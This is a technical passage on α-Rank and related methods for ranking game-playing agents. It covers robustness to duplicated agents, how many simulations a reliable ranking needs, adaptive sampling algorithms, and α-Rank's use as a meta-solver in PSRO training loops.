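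Marris and colleagues avoid having to select an equilibrium. In their method, a mediator draws a strategy profile from a known distribution and tells each player what to play. A strategy's rating is the average gain from always playing it instead of following the mediator, which is zero or negative. The method chooses the distribution that makes the highest rating as low as possible, fixes that rating, and repeats the process for the other strategies. Adding a copy of a strategy doesn't change the ratings, because the copy offers the same gain as the original.

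These methods produce many ties. Marris and colleagues rated language models on 18 sets of tasks from 2024, and four shared first place because each was strong in a different area. In *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) regard such ties as a merit, since a rating shouldn't separate strategies that beat one another in a cycle. But ties don't help an analyst who has to select one agent from the running example.

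Even with clone invariance, the ranking can also change when an added agent is not a clone. Adding D with its results at 60–40 lowers C's equilibrium probability from 2/7 to zero, and A, B and D get one third each.

### Whether copies should count

A defender of α-Rank can reply that its scores describe how often a particular population uses each agent, so they should change when the available alternatives change. This fits the aim of Omidshafiei and colleagues, who intend the scores to be descriptive rather than prescriptive.

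The reply is enough when the list of agents reflects the population under study. Suppose two companies sell the same trading program under different names, and new traders pick a name at random. The program then enters the market twice as often as each of its rivals, and a model that left this out would make worse predictions. A score of 0.4 for the program that beats it would be correct.

When the list of strategies reflects the analyst's habits, the number of times a strategy appears isn't evidence of how often anyone would try it. For example, A may appear twice only because a script saved its network twice. The same applies if one team submits five variants of its program to a contest and another submits one.

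Copying an agent changes the α-Rank result only because the method assumes that a newcomer is equally likely to use any agent on the list. If newcomers instead use each of the two copies of A half as often as B or C, the balance equations become a = b/2 for each copy and b = c. B and C then have one third each again, and the copies share the remaining third. An analyst could therefore make α-Rank ignore copies by adjusting how often newcomers use each agent, but would first have to decide which agents count as copies.

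Ignoring copies can also discard useful information. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects to Nash averaging because a method that ignores copied tasks cannot give important tasks more weight, and may assess agents on only a few tasks despite data on many more. The same reasoning applies to opponents. If most human chess players favor one style, a test of chess programs for human customers should probably include that style more than once. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that their method takes control away from users who may have good reasons to prefer other weights.

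### Checks on a finished table

*Leave-one-out rankings* show how much a result depends on each agent. For each agent, the analyst recalculates the scores with that agent removed from the table. This requires no new simulations. The four-agent game gives the following results.

| Agent left out | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | – | 1 | 0 |
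| C | 0.333 | 0.333 | – | 0.333 |
| D | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | – |

B never ranks below another agent, but it no longer ranks first alone if C or D is removed. C's second place is even less stable, since C can move to first, last or a tie. Reporting only the top row would hide these changes.

The check can miss the effect of duplicates. If A enters three times, C leads with 3/7, and removing one copy of A still leaves C first with 2/5. The ranking looks stable, although C would only tie for first if A had entered once. It is better to remove whole families of related agents together, such as all the snapshots from one training run.

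Another precaution is to merge duplicates before calculating the scores. Exact copies can be merged by pooling their games, which also makes the estimated payoffs more precise. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) recommends merging duplicates in systems that learn from human preferences, but notes that this offers no guarantee for approximate copies, such as two answers that differ by a synonym. There is no natural threshold for when two agents are similar enough to merge.

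The distance that Liu and colleagues use is a reasonable starting point. It averages the squared difference between two strategies' payoffs over everything the other players might do. The square root of this distance is 17 or 18 percentage points between any two of A, B and C, and zero between exact copies.

A small distance doesn't make a merger safe, however. Suppose a new version of A beats both A and C in 51% of games and B in 60%. It is only about 3 points from A by this measure, but it beats everyone and would take all the frequency at infinite α. Merging it with A would hide this. But confirming a 51% win rate takes around 10,000 games, and an analyst might reasonably not want the whole ranking to depend on such a small edge. Calculating the scores with and without the merger shows whether it matters.

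An analyst should also report which agents belong to the sink component and which of them beat which. Unlike the scores, membership doesn't change when an exact copy is added, provided that copies count as one agent. By the newcomer rule, a new agent leaves the sink unchanged, enlarges it, or replaces it by beating every other agent. If the sink contains only one agent, adding copies can't put a different agent first. If it contains the entire strategy set, as in the four-agent game, the order of the scores depends heavily on which agents the analyst included and how many times each one appears.

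## How many simulations a ranking needs: bounds and sampling experiments

With a limited sample of games, an arrow in the response graph can point the wrong way. In the running example, C's true win rate against A is 55%. If A happens to win more of the sampled games than C, A's infinite-α score rises from one third to 1.

| Games between A and C | Chance that A comes out ahead |
|---|---|
| 100 | 13% |
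| 400 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% |

A 100-game match between A and C also ends in a tie about 5% of the time. In the original model with a population of 50, a tie gives A 96% of the score. Counting these ties, a sample of this size puts A far ahead about 18% of the time. B comes out ahead of A in just under 2% of 100-game matches, and B then appears to beat both rivals and gets the whole score.

A wrong arrow between two agents that both lose to the whole sink component does no harm, because both score zero anyway.

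The jump from one third to 1 also exaggerates how much the mistake hurts somebody who only wants a good agent. That person would choose A, and an opponent who knew this could win 55% of games by playing C.

### Clones measured with noise

If the strategy set contains two copies of A and the analyst doesn't know it, one copy nearly always wins more of the games between them by luck. That copy then looks slightly better and scores 0.3 while the other scores 0.1, although each would score 0.2 with exact payoffs.

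More games make this error more likely. Two identical agents tie in 8% of 100-game matches but only 0.8% of 10,000-game matches. A better check is to split the recorded games into two halves and rank each separately, because identical agents will swap places between the halves about half the time.

Counting every unclear result as a tie would fix the copies' scores but could distort others. In the original three-agent game, C is expected to beat A 220–180 in 400 games, which falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Treating that result as a tie would put A far ahead.

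### Two theorems about sample size

Rowland and colleagues prove how many runs are enough in each regime. For infinite α, they assume that every payoff lies between −M and M. They also assume a minimum gap, Δ, between any two average payoffs that α-Rank compares, meaning one player's payoffs from two of its strategies when the others keep theirs. All the arrows then come out right with probability at least 1 − δ if every profile gets more than

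8M² log(2|S|K/δ) / Δ²

runs, where |S| is the number of profiles, K is the number of players and log is the natural logarithm.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded independent numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. An arrow can flip only if at least one of the two averages is off by Δ/2 or more. The inequality gives the number of runs that keeps the chance of such an error below δ/(|S|K) for a single average. The table contains |S|K averages, so the chance that any of them is that far off is at most δ.

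Dividing δ among the averages addresses the multiple comparisons problem, which Areyan Viqueira and colleagues discuss. A table with 100 profiles and two players has 200 averages, and if each had its own 95% interval, about ten of the intervals would miss the true value. The correction requires few extra simulations because |S| appears only inside the logarithm.

The gap Δ affects the number of games far more than the number of profiles does. With 100 profiles, two players, M = 1 and δ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 6,600 games per profile (about 660,000 in total) if Δ = 0.1, and about 166,000 per profile (about 17 million in total) if Δ = 0.02. Increasing the number of profiles to 1,000 would raise the requirement per profile by only 28%.

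These numbers are conservative. In the two-population version of the running example, the smallest gap is 0.05. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0 is equivalent to M = 1/2, because only differences between payoffs matter. With nine profiles and δ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 4,700 games per profile. The single-population version needs only the winner of each of the three pairings, and about 200 games per pairing are enough to identify all three winners nine times in ten. The theorem has to hold for every possible distribution of payoffs, and it doesn't use the fact that an agent must break even against its own copy.

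The theorem for finite α limits the error in each score instead of requiring every arrow to be right. Its bound is too large to use. One factor is the square of a sum,

C(|S|, 1) × 1^|S| + C(|S|, 2) × 2^|S| + … + C(|S|, |S|−1) × (|S|−1)^|S|.

For 100 profiles, this sum is about 10²¹². With M = 1, m = 50 and α = 0.1, the theorem would require more than 10⁴⁰⁰ games per profile. The sum comes from a general result about how errors in transition probabilities affect a Markov chain's long-run frequencies, and that result must cover the worst possible chain. The bound also grows exponentially with α and m because the proof divides by the smallest possible takeover probability.

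### ResponseGraphUCB

The infinite-α theorem is also hard to apply in practice, because an analyst rarely knows the smallest gap before running the simulations. Rowland and colleagues therefore designed ResponseGraphUCB, an algorithm that uses the results so far to choose what to simulate next. "UCB" stands for "upper confidence bound", a term from research on bandit problems, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them.

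The algorithm starts with a list of all the comparisons that determine the response graph. It simulates one profile, updates that profile's average payoffs and confidence intervals, and removes every comparison that is now clear. It repeats this until the list is empty. Rowland and colleagues tried four rules for choosing the next profile:

- *Uniform*: pick at random among all profiles that still appear in an unresolved comparison.
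- *Uniform-exhaustive*: pick an unresolved comparison at random and simulate both of its profiles until it is clear.
- *Valence-weighted*: favor profiles that appear in many unresolved comparisons, with probability proportional to the square of that number.
- *Count-weighted*: pick the profile with the fewest runs so far among those with unresolved comparisons.

A comparison is clear when the confidence intervals of its two payoffs no longer overlap. Intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality work for any bounded payoff, while Clopper–Pearson intervals are narrower but work only for wins and losses. If an agent wins 380 of 400 games, the 95% Hoeffding interval for its win rate runs from 88% to 100% and the Clopper–Pearson interval from about 92% to 97%. A relaxed version of either test accepts a comparison once the overlap is smaller than a chosen amount, which saves simulations but gives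 up the guarantee.

The algorithm checks the intervals after every game, which gives it many chances to stop on a misleading run of results, so the proof of correctness requires higher confidence from each interval as the number of games grows. With suitable intervals, the algorithm finds the whole response graph with probability at least 1 − δ. With Hoeffding intervals, the number of samples it needs grows roughly as 1/Δ², as in the fixed-sample theorem, but the analyst doesn't have to know Δ.

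This guarantee excludes exact ties. If two of the payoffs are equal, as they are for clones, no finite number of games can reliably settle which is larger, and the algorithm may never stop. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues avoid this problem with an adaptive algorithm that aims for a chosen accuracy. It samples in growing batches and stops sampling a payoff once its estimate is accurate enough for estimating equilibria. Two identical agents don't keep it from stopping, because it only has to establish that their payoffs are close.

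Knowing that a game is symmetric can save many simulations. In a small game with two agents, ResponseGraphUCB needed 244 runs at 90% confidence. It needed only 20 when Rowland and colleagues set it up to use the facts that the game was symmetric and that one player's win was the other's loss. Each agent's result against its own copy was then known in advance, and each game between the two agents also gave the payoffs with their seats swapped.

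### Soccer, poker and random games

Rowland and colleagues tested sampling on three kinds of game. The *Bernoulli games* were random two-player zero-sum games whose payoffs were probabilities of winning, excluding cases too close to even. The soccer meta-game had ten agents trained in a physics simulator, and the Kuhn poker meta-game had three players with three agents each. The researchers treated known payoff tables as the truth and drew random winners from them instead of running new soccer or poker games, which let them compare every estimated ranking with the correct one.

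Without adaptive sampling, reasonably accurate scores at finite α needed on the order of 1,000 samples per profile in soccer and poker, far fewer than the finite-α theorem requires.

ResponseGraphUCB had a harder task because it needed to determine every arrow. In soccer, each of the two players has 45 pairs of agents to compare against each of the opponent's ten choices, which makes 900 comparisons. Rowland and colleagues capped the budget at 100,000 games, an average of 1,000 for each of the 100 profiles, and all the unrelaxed versions used the full budget. Even if every gap had been at least 0.1, the infinite-α theorem would have required about 1,660 games per profile. The single-population ranking depends on only 45 match results, so an analyst who needs only that ranking can avoid most of this work.

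The relaxed Clopper–Pearson versions needed roughly a tenth as many samples as the others and still made reasonably few errors. For an analyst who can run only a fixed number of simulations, they are probably a better choice than a method whose guarantee requires more simulations than that.

Requiring more certainty about each arrow sometimes produced more wrong arrows overall. With a strict error tolerance, the uniform-exhaustive rule used most of the soccer games on a few very close comparisons and estimated others badly. With a looser tolerance, it spread the games more widely and made fewer errors in total.

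The researchers also counted how many pairs of agents the estimated ranking put in the wrong order. A pair tied in only one of the two rankings counted as half an error. Errors fell with more samples for α-Rank and Elo in soccer and for α-Rank in poker. The poker results varied much more between trials. Rowland and colleagues suggest this is because more of the payoff gaps in poker were close to zero, an explanation that fits the 1/Δ² in the theorem.

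Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) report a comparable figure for language models in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*. They paired ten models in five classic games, such as Chicken and a sealed-bid auction, and estimated what share of the differences between models a statistical test could detect with various numbers of runs. That share leveled off at about 150 runs in every game, and they used 300.

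Some comparisons can remain uncertain even after results level off. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops among several battlefields, six of the ten models had average scores within 0.3 points of one another on a 100-point scale. Their margins of error after 300 runs per matchup were 0.2 or 0.3 points. If the head-to-head results are as close as the averages, an infinite-α ranking of these models would depend largely on chance.

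### Simulating only what affects the ranking

ResponseGraphUCB tries to determine every arrow, including those that don't affect the scores. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* introduced a method that concentrates on the arrows that do affect them. It starts with a Gaussian process, used as a probability distribution over possible payoff tables, which can model some payoffs as related. Each possible table implies an α-Rank result, so the method also has a distribution over rankings. It then runs the simulation expected to reduce uncertainty about the ranking the most.

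For example, suppose an analyst is 87% sure that C beats A and has no idea which of two weak agents beats the other. Both weak agents lose to A, B and C, so finding out which is better would supply one bit of information about the response graph but none about the ranking. Learning whether C beats A would supply only about 0.56 bits, but all of it would bear on the ranking. The information-gain method therefore simulates A against C, whereas ResponseGraphUCB would keep simulating the weak agents against each other until it determined which one wins.

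The paper's "2 Good, 2 Bad" game, with two strong and two weak agents, tests this difference directly. A larger version has three strong agents and five weak ones. Ten of its 28 pairings are between weak agents, so a method that needs every arrow does much more irrelevant work. The information-gain approach outperformed ResponseGraphUCB in these games. A variant of this approach uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the scores are likely to move, instead of only the reduction in uncertainty.

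The method needs fewer simulations but more computation. Choosing a single simulation can require 80,000 α-Rank calculations, which would take 80 seconds at a millisecond each. That is short compared with a simulation that takes seven hours, as in the supply-chain competition, but the method makes little sense for two chess programs that finish a game in a few seconds.

### Filling in missing results

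With hundreds of agents, playing every pair even once may take too much computation. *Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2021) estimates the missing results from the ones available. The method relies on similar agents getting similar results against the same opponents.

The *rank* of a payoff matrix, which is unrelated to the ranking of agents, is the smallest number of rows needed to build all the others by scaling and adding. Du and colleagues prove that for n agents and a payoff matrix of rank r, a number of randomly chosen entries proportional to nr log n is enough for an accurate result. Their algorithm, OptEval, evaluates a random set of pairs of agents, fills in the rest of the matrix with a standard completion method, and runs α-Rank on the result.

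The saving depends on the game. Du and colleagues list a game with 1,000 agents and rank 2, whose matrix has a million entries and for which nr log n is about 14,000, although the theorem multiplies nr log n by a constant that depends on the matrix. A table of 888 agents from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, has the full rank of 888, so nr log n is larger than the total number of entries and the theorem guarantees no saving.

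OptEval still approximated the AlphaStar table with rank 32. It needed 60% to 80% fewer entries across selected real-world games with exact payoffs. The theorem for noisy payoffs is much less useful, because it contains the same enormous sum as the finite-α bound.

Rowland and colleagues had already tried matrix completion on the soccer data. They filled in the table as win probabilities, odds and log-odds, and log-odds generally gave the fewest ranking errors. Elo's model helps to explain why, because if it were exactly right, each log-odds entry would be the difference between two ratings and the table would have rank 2 at most. Rowland and colleagues suggest matrix completion when the analyst can't play every profile at least once, and adaptive sampling otherwise.

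Completion is riskier at infinite α. Every entry in a completed table can be accurate to within two percentage points, and an agent that wins 51% of its games against another can still be listed at 49%. Completion may also smooth out an unusual result between two agents that otherwise fit the general pattern, and that result may be what creates a cycle.

### Active evaluation and adaptive tournaments

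More recent work treats the choice of what to measure as a general problem. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* defines a loop in which, each round, an algorithm chooses a task and two agents, receives their scores and reports a ranking. The algorithm's error is the distance between its ranking and the true one, averaged over all rounds, so finding a good ranking earlier lowers the error. The paper compares 17 algorithms, but α-Rank is not among them.

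For a full ranking of eight agents, this error is the share of pairs in the wrong order. On synthetic data where the tasks mostly agreed about which agents were better, the average error over 10,000 rounds was 0.2% for averaging scores, 0.6% for Elo and 8.8% for Nash averaging. On data from 57 Atari games, averaging scores had an error of 26%, while Elo's was 1.1%. Soft Condorcet Optimization, which adjusts ratings to contradict as few results as possible, had the lowest error there, 0.8%.

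These figures mainly compare ways of turning results into a ranking. They are of little use for deciding how best to choose the next game, since 11 of the 17 algorithms chose both tasks and agents at random. The test also assumes that one true order exists. For Atari, the researchers defined it as the order that disagrees least with the rankings in the individual games. This definition suits Soft Condorcet Optimization, which minimizes almost the same quantity. When agents beat one another in a cycle, there is no such true order, so the experiment doesn't show how efficiently one could estimate an α-Rank score.

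The scheduler in Kaggle's Game Arena shows the danger of carrying methods over from one kind of ranking to another. Plomecka and colleagues set a target number of games for each pair of language models and fit a Bradley–Terry model, which is mathematically equivalent to Elo. Once the fit gives more than 95% confidence about which language model is stronger, the scheduler starts to reduce that pair's target. This reduced the number of games by about 62%.

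Stopping early is sensible for a leaderboard that assumes a single strength per model, but it could be a serious mistake for α-Rank. In the running example, the best Elo fit rates A 47 points above C because A does better against B than C does. With 400 games per pair, such a fit would give more than 99.9% confidence that A is stronger than C, although C wins 55% of their games. The scheduler would then cut back on games between A and C, the pair for which more games are most needed.

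### From uncertain payoffs to uncertain rankings

Some uncertainty remains however an analyst chooses the simulations. Rowland and colleagues show how to convert intervals for the payoffs into an interval for each α-Rank score at infinite α. This interval runs from the lowest to the highest score that any response graph consistent with the payoff intervals would give.

Suppose the win rates in 100 games per pairing match the true rates in the running example. The 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals are about 49.7% to 69.7% for A against B, 60% to 79% for B against C, and 45% to 65% for C against A. Only the interval for B against C excludes 50%, so only that arrow is certain. A scores 1 if it beats both rivals, and B scores 1 if it beats A as well as C. The score intervals are therefore 0 to 1 for A and B, and 0 to one third for C. With 1,000 games per pairing and the same win rates, all three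 arrows are certain and each score interval shrinks to the single value one third.

With many agents, there are too many graphs to try them all. Forty-five uncertain arrows allow about 35 trillion combinations. The method instead uses the fact that a profile's long-run frequency equals one divided by its *mean return time*, the average number of steps until the chain is next at that profile. In the three-agent cycle, a population at A stays there with probability one half, which counts as a return after one step. Otherwise it moves to C, then takes an average of two steps to reach B and two more to get back to A. The mean return time is 1 + 1/2 × 4 = 3, so A's score is one third.

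To find A's highest possible score, the analyst then points the uncertain arrows so that the chain returns to A as fast as possible. This is a shortest-path problem, similar to one that researchers had studied for Google's PageRank. Each arrow connects two profiles, so choosing its direction separately at each end might point it both ways. Rowland and colleagues prove that ignoring this conflict doesn't change the best value, so standard methods can solve the problem. When there may be several sinks, the analyst also has to repeat the calculation with smaller and smaller perturbations of the chain.

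These intervals show which scores are possible but not how likely each one is. For example, A would score 0 only if B were the stronger agent, which is improbable given the data. Bootstrapping the payoff table many times and running α-Rank on each version shows how often each ranking occurs.

With the same 100 games per pairing, about 80% of the alternative tables produce the three-way tie. A gets the whole score in about 13% and B in about 2%, and the rest contain a tied match. Reporting these shares is better than reporting an average, because A's mean score of nearly one half is far from its score in most of the tables.

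Plomecka and colleagues use 500 such resamples to calculate 95% intervals for their leaderboard ratings. The bootstrap is simple and works with any ranking method, but Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that it can be too optimistic when payoffs are skewed or include rare extreme values. The problem is clear in very small samples. If an agent wins all three of its games against another, every resample also contains three wins, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the same record runs from 29% to 100%.

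### Does a smaller α help?

In the experiments with finite α, Rowland and colleagues found that smaller values of α needed fewer samples. They say this is because weaker selection makes the strategies perform almost equally well, so they are easier to rank. The running example partly supports this. For a population of 50, the table shows how A's score changes if the analyst measures A's win rate against C as 51% instead of the true 45%.

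| α | A's true score | A's score after the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.410 | 0.476 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.916 |
| 10 | 0.421 | above 0.999 |
| infinite | 0.333 | 1 |

A small α protects the scores from a wrong arrow, and this matters even more when a game has several sinks. Suppose two players each receive 1 if they make the same choice, X or Y, and 0 otherwise. The outcomes (X, X) and (Y, Y) should get equal scores. If sampling error raises the measured payoff for (X, X) from 1 to 1.01, α-Rank's Markov chain spends about 51% of its time at (X, X) when α = 0.1, but more than 99% when α = 10.

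But stable scores don't guarantee a stable order. At α = 0 every agent has the same score, so the sampling error is zero and the ranking contains no information. At α = 0.1, A leads B by only 0.03. Even if the other two results are exact, B overtakes A whenever A wins 43% or less of the sampled games against C. This happens about 38% of the time with 100 games and 11% with 1,000.

At α = 1, A has a much larger lead, and B catches up only if A's measured win rate against C falls to 40%. With 1,000 games, that happens less than once in a thousand samples. A moderate α therefore gives the most reliable order in this example, but the best value depends on the payoffs. An analyst can look for it by running the α sweep on every bootstrap table, which requires no further games and shows the values of α at which the order stays the same under resampling.

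## Using α-Rank to train new strategies

An analyst can add agents to the strategy set during the analysis, training each new one against those already in it. The analyst then uses the solution of the meta-game both to rank the agents and to choose the next agent's training opponents.

### The PSRO loop

Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced the standard procedure, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). "Policy" is the machine-learning term for a strategy, and an "oracle" is any method that produces a good reply to given opponents. Lanctot and colleagues had observed that agents trained together can adapt too closely to one another and then do worse with unfamiliar agents, so PSRO trains agents against a mixture of opponents. It starts with one agent per player, often one that moves randomly, and repeats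 four steps.

1. Solve the meta-game, which gives each agent a probability. The method that does this is the *meta-solver*.
2. For each player, train a new agent to earn as much as possible against opponents drawn with these probabilities.
3. Add the new agents to the strategy set.
4. Simulate the new profiles and enter their average payoffs in the table.

The loop stops when training produces no new strategies. The opponents don't change during step 2, so any method for training a single agent by trial and error will work.

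Several older methods are versions of PSRO with different meta-solvers. If the meta-solver gives all the probability to the newest agent, PSRO becomes self-play. If it gives every agent an equal share, PSRO becomes fictitious play, a method from 1951. If it computes a Nash equilibrium, PSRO becomes double oracle, which in two-player zero-sum games eventually finds an equilibrium of the underlying game.

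Outside those games, equilibria are hard to compute and a game may have several. Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) therefore used α-Rank, in the limit of infinite α, as the meta-solver in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*. They wanted the loop to find the sink component of the underlying game, where α-Rank would put all its weight if it were run on every strategy.

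### How a best response can miss the sink

Replacing only the meta-solver doesn't achieve this. The symmetric zero-sum game below is Muller and colleagues' counterexample, with numbers in place of their symbols and two labels swapped. Each entry is the payoff to the agent on the left.

| | A | B | C | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | −1 | −10 | −0.1 |
| B | −100 | 0 | 10 | 1 | −0.1 |
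| C | 1 | −10 | 0 | 10 | −0.1 |
| D | 10 | −1 | −10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| X | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

X beats everyone, so X alone is the sink. Suppose the loop starts with A.

- The best response to A is D, which earns 10. D beats A and gets all of α-Rank's weight.
- The best response to D is C, which also earns 10. C beats both A and D and gets all the weight.
- The best response to C is B, which earns 10 again.

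A, B, C and D now beat one another in the same pattern as in the earlier four-agent game, so their frequencies are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. (Muller and colleagues print slightly different frequencies, which lead to the same result.) Against this mixture, A earns 0.4 × 100 − 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 38.7, while X earns 0.1. The best response is therefore A, which is already in the set, so the loop stops without finding X.

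The failure occurs because α-Rank at infinite α depends only on who wins, while the training step depends on how much they win by. A Nash meta-solver would have found X in this game. No agent in the set can earn more than zero against an equilibrium of a symmetric zero-sum game, so X's payoff of 0.1 would have made it the best response.

### The preference-based best response

Muller and colleagues changed the training step to match α-Rank. Their *preference-based best response* is the agent that beats the largest share of the mixture, regardless of the margins. In a game with one population, the score of a candidate σ is

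the sum of πᵢ over all agents i that σ beats,

where πᵢ is agent i's α-Rank frequency. This sum is proportional to how often the current population would switch to σ if somebody added it. In the example, A scores 0.4 for beating B, B scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, C scores 0.3, and D scores 0.2. X scores 1, so the loop adds it.

With several populations, the score is the share of α-Rank's weight on profiles where the player would gain by switching to σ. If the response graph has several sinks, the method trains a new agent for each player against each sink separately.

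Win rates can produce the same conflict as the large payoffs above. Suppose A, B and C each have one third of the weight, and training could produce either of two agents. The first wins 51% of games against each of them. The second wins 90% against A and 45% against B and C, for an average of 60%. The second agent is the best response, but the first is the preference-based response and would get all the weight in the ranking at infinite α. Someone who wants an agent to play against this mixture would probably prefer the second.

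The preference-based response is also harder to train. Standard learning methods maximise average payoff, whereas this objective depends on the sign of the average payoff against each opponent. Muller and colleagues prove that a best response is also a preference-based one in symmetric two-player games where every pairing has a certain winner, and in those where payoffs depend only on the difference between two skill ratings, as in Elo. Neither result covers the running example, where the winners are uncertain and the agents form a cycle.

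### What the loop is guaranteed to find

The results depend on the number of populations and on whether the training step may return an agent that is already in the set.

| Populations | Training step | Guaranteed to be in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| one | best response | possibly nothing from the sink |
| one | preference-based | at least a cycle from the sink, or its only member |
| several | preference-based | possibly nothing from any sink |
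| one or several | preference-based, new agents only | at least one whole sink |

A cycle from the sink isn't always enough to get the ranking right. In the four-agent game, suppose the set contains A, B and C, which are tied in the ranking at one third each. Each beats one of the others, so each scores one third. D beats only A, so it also scores one third. If the training step breaks this tie in favour of an existing agent, the loop stops with a three-way tie in the ranking, although B would lead with 0.4 if D were included.

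Restricting the search to new agents with a positive score fixes this. The loop then stops only when no untried agent beats any member of the current sink. By the newcomer rule, adding the remaining agents then wouldn't change the scores.

The third row of the table comes from a three-player game where the only route to the sink requires player 1 to add its third strategy first. Player 1 already has its second strategy, which scores higher, so the loop stops before player 3 has any reason to make the next change.

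Muller and colleagues also prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses only members of the sink. An agent outside the sink loses to every agent in it, so switching to it can't help. Any set that contains the whole sink therefore contains an equilibrium. All these guarantees assume exact payoffs and a training step that always finds the best candidate, which neural networks don't provide.

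### Random games, poker and soccer

Muller and colleagues first compared the two training steps in random general-sum games with two to five players, where a computer could find both responses exactly. They generated a million games of each size. The largest had five players with 30 strategies each, or about 24 million profiles. They measured the share of profiles in the meta-game's sinks that also belonged to a sink of the underlying game. This share was usually above 95% or below 5%, so a run tended to either succeed or fail almost completely. The preference-based response found more of the true sinks at every size. It was designed for that criterion, so the experiment confirms that the method works as intended but does not show that its agents are better in any other sense.

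The poker experiments used best responses throughout, so they test α-Rank as a meta-solver without the new training step. Muller and colleagues simulated 100 games per profile, computed best responses exactly, and averaged the results of two runs. They measured the sum of the players' regrets.

In two-player Kuhn poker, regret fell towards zero about equally fast with α-Rank, an exact Nash solver and *projected replicator dynamics* (PRD), and more slowly with equal weights. PRD simulates the replicator dynamics while keeping every agent's probability above a minimum. α-Rank was also competitive with the Nash solver in two-player Leduc poker, which has six cards and two rounds of betting.

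A fifth meta-solver, rectified Nash, stalled after finding only five distinct strategies. It trains an agent only against opponents that the agent already beats. Player 1's first trained agent won 0.49 chips per game against a random opponent but lost 0.18 chips per game to player 2's trained agent. Player 1 therefore kept training against the random opponent and producing the same agent. Rectified Nash was intended only for symmetric games, and poker is not symmetric.

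With three to five players, an exact Nash solver was no longer practical. α-Rank and PRD did about equally well in Kuhn poker. In three-player Leduc poker, α-Rank reduced regret fastest, and equal weights beat PRD for much of the run.

Muller and colleagues trained 32 neural networks at once to play simulated soccer. After each round of a billion learning steps, the three best networks joined the strategy set. Half of the training was self-play and half was against the set. In games of three against three, the eight best agents trained with α-Rank did clearly better than the eight best trained with equal weights. A second experiment, with teams of two, compared α-Rank with self-play alone.

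The two versions in the soccer comparison differed both in how they weighted opponents and in how they chose which networks to keep. The α-Rank version used α-Rank for both, while the equal-weights version chose networks by Nash averaging. The α-Rank version's advantage may therefore have come from better opponents or better selection. Muller and colleagues call the soccer results preliminary.

### Judging the whole strategy set

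The poker curves plot the regret of each method's own solution, so they mix the quality of the strategies a method found with the quality of the probabilities it chose for them. In *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021) found this problem in several PSRO papers, including one from their own group.

One of their examples is a symmetric zero-sum game with three strategies. Strategy 3 earns 3 against strategy 1, and strategy 2 earns 2 against strategy 3 and 0.1 against strategy 1. Starting from strategy 1, both double oracle and fictitious play add strategy 3. Double oracle's solution plays only strategy 3, and a player could gain 2 by switching to strategy 2. Fictitious play gives strategies 1 and 3 a probability of one half each, and a player could gain at most 1.5 by switching. Fictitious play therefore seems to be ahead, although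 both methods have the same set of strategies.

In the next round, fictitious play finds strategy 3 again and raises its weight to two thirds, which lowers the method's regret to 1.37 without adding a new strategy. Double oracle finds strategy 2, which is the equilibrium, and its regret falls to zero.

Wang and colleagues argue for judging the set of strategies as a whole. They use the *minimum-regret constrained profile*, the mixture of strategies in the set that leaves players the least to gain by switching to any strategy in the underlying game. With strategies 1 and 3, this mixture plays strategy 3 about 59% of the time, and its regret is 1.22 per player. This minimum regret never rises when the set grows, and it is zero exactly when the set contains an equilibrium.

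Finding that mixture takes a lot of computation because the analyst needs a best response to every mixture considered along the way. When that is too much to compute, Wang and colleagues recommend applying one solver to all the strategy sets, preferably the one that gives the lowest regrets. In Leduc poker, PRD seemed far better than double oracle when each method used its own solution, but the gap shrank once the researchers applied PRD to both sets. Muller and colleagues' results therefore show that α-Rank's solutions had similar regret to a Nash solver's, but not that α-Rank finds equally good strategies.

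Testing agents only against other trained agents can also mislead. Wang and colleagues pooled the strategies from several methods and measured regret within the pool. Some solutions with high regret in the full game had low regret in the pool, and the ranking of the methods changed. The soccer experiment had to rely on such a pool because nobody can compute an exact best response in that game.

### Newer meta-solvers

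*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares meta-solvers by the best mixture each set of strategies allows, as Wang and colleagues recommend, and gives every method the same amount of play. Its largest game is Goofspiel with 13 cards, in which players bid cards from their hands for a series of prizes. The table shows the estimated regret of the best mixture after different numbers of training steps, averaged over four runs.

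| Method | 19 million | 77 million | 154 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| PSRO with α-Rank | 0.459 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| PSRO with Nash | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with equal weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| PSRO with PRD | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.366 |

α-Rank had a clear lead over Nash early on, but the final difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Global PSRO, the new method, finished with about a quarter of α-Rank's regret. It trains several candidates against different mixtures, estimates how good the strategy set would be with each one added, and keeps the best.

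Some meta-solvers, including α-Rank and Nash, use only the payoffs among existing agents. Zhang and colleagues also prove that for every such solver, there are games of any size where PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy. In some of these games, PSRO would need only a few rounds with better-chosen opponents.

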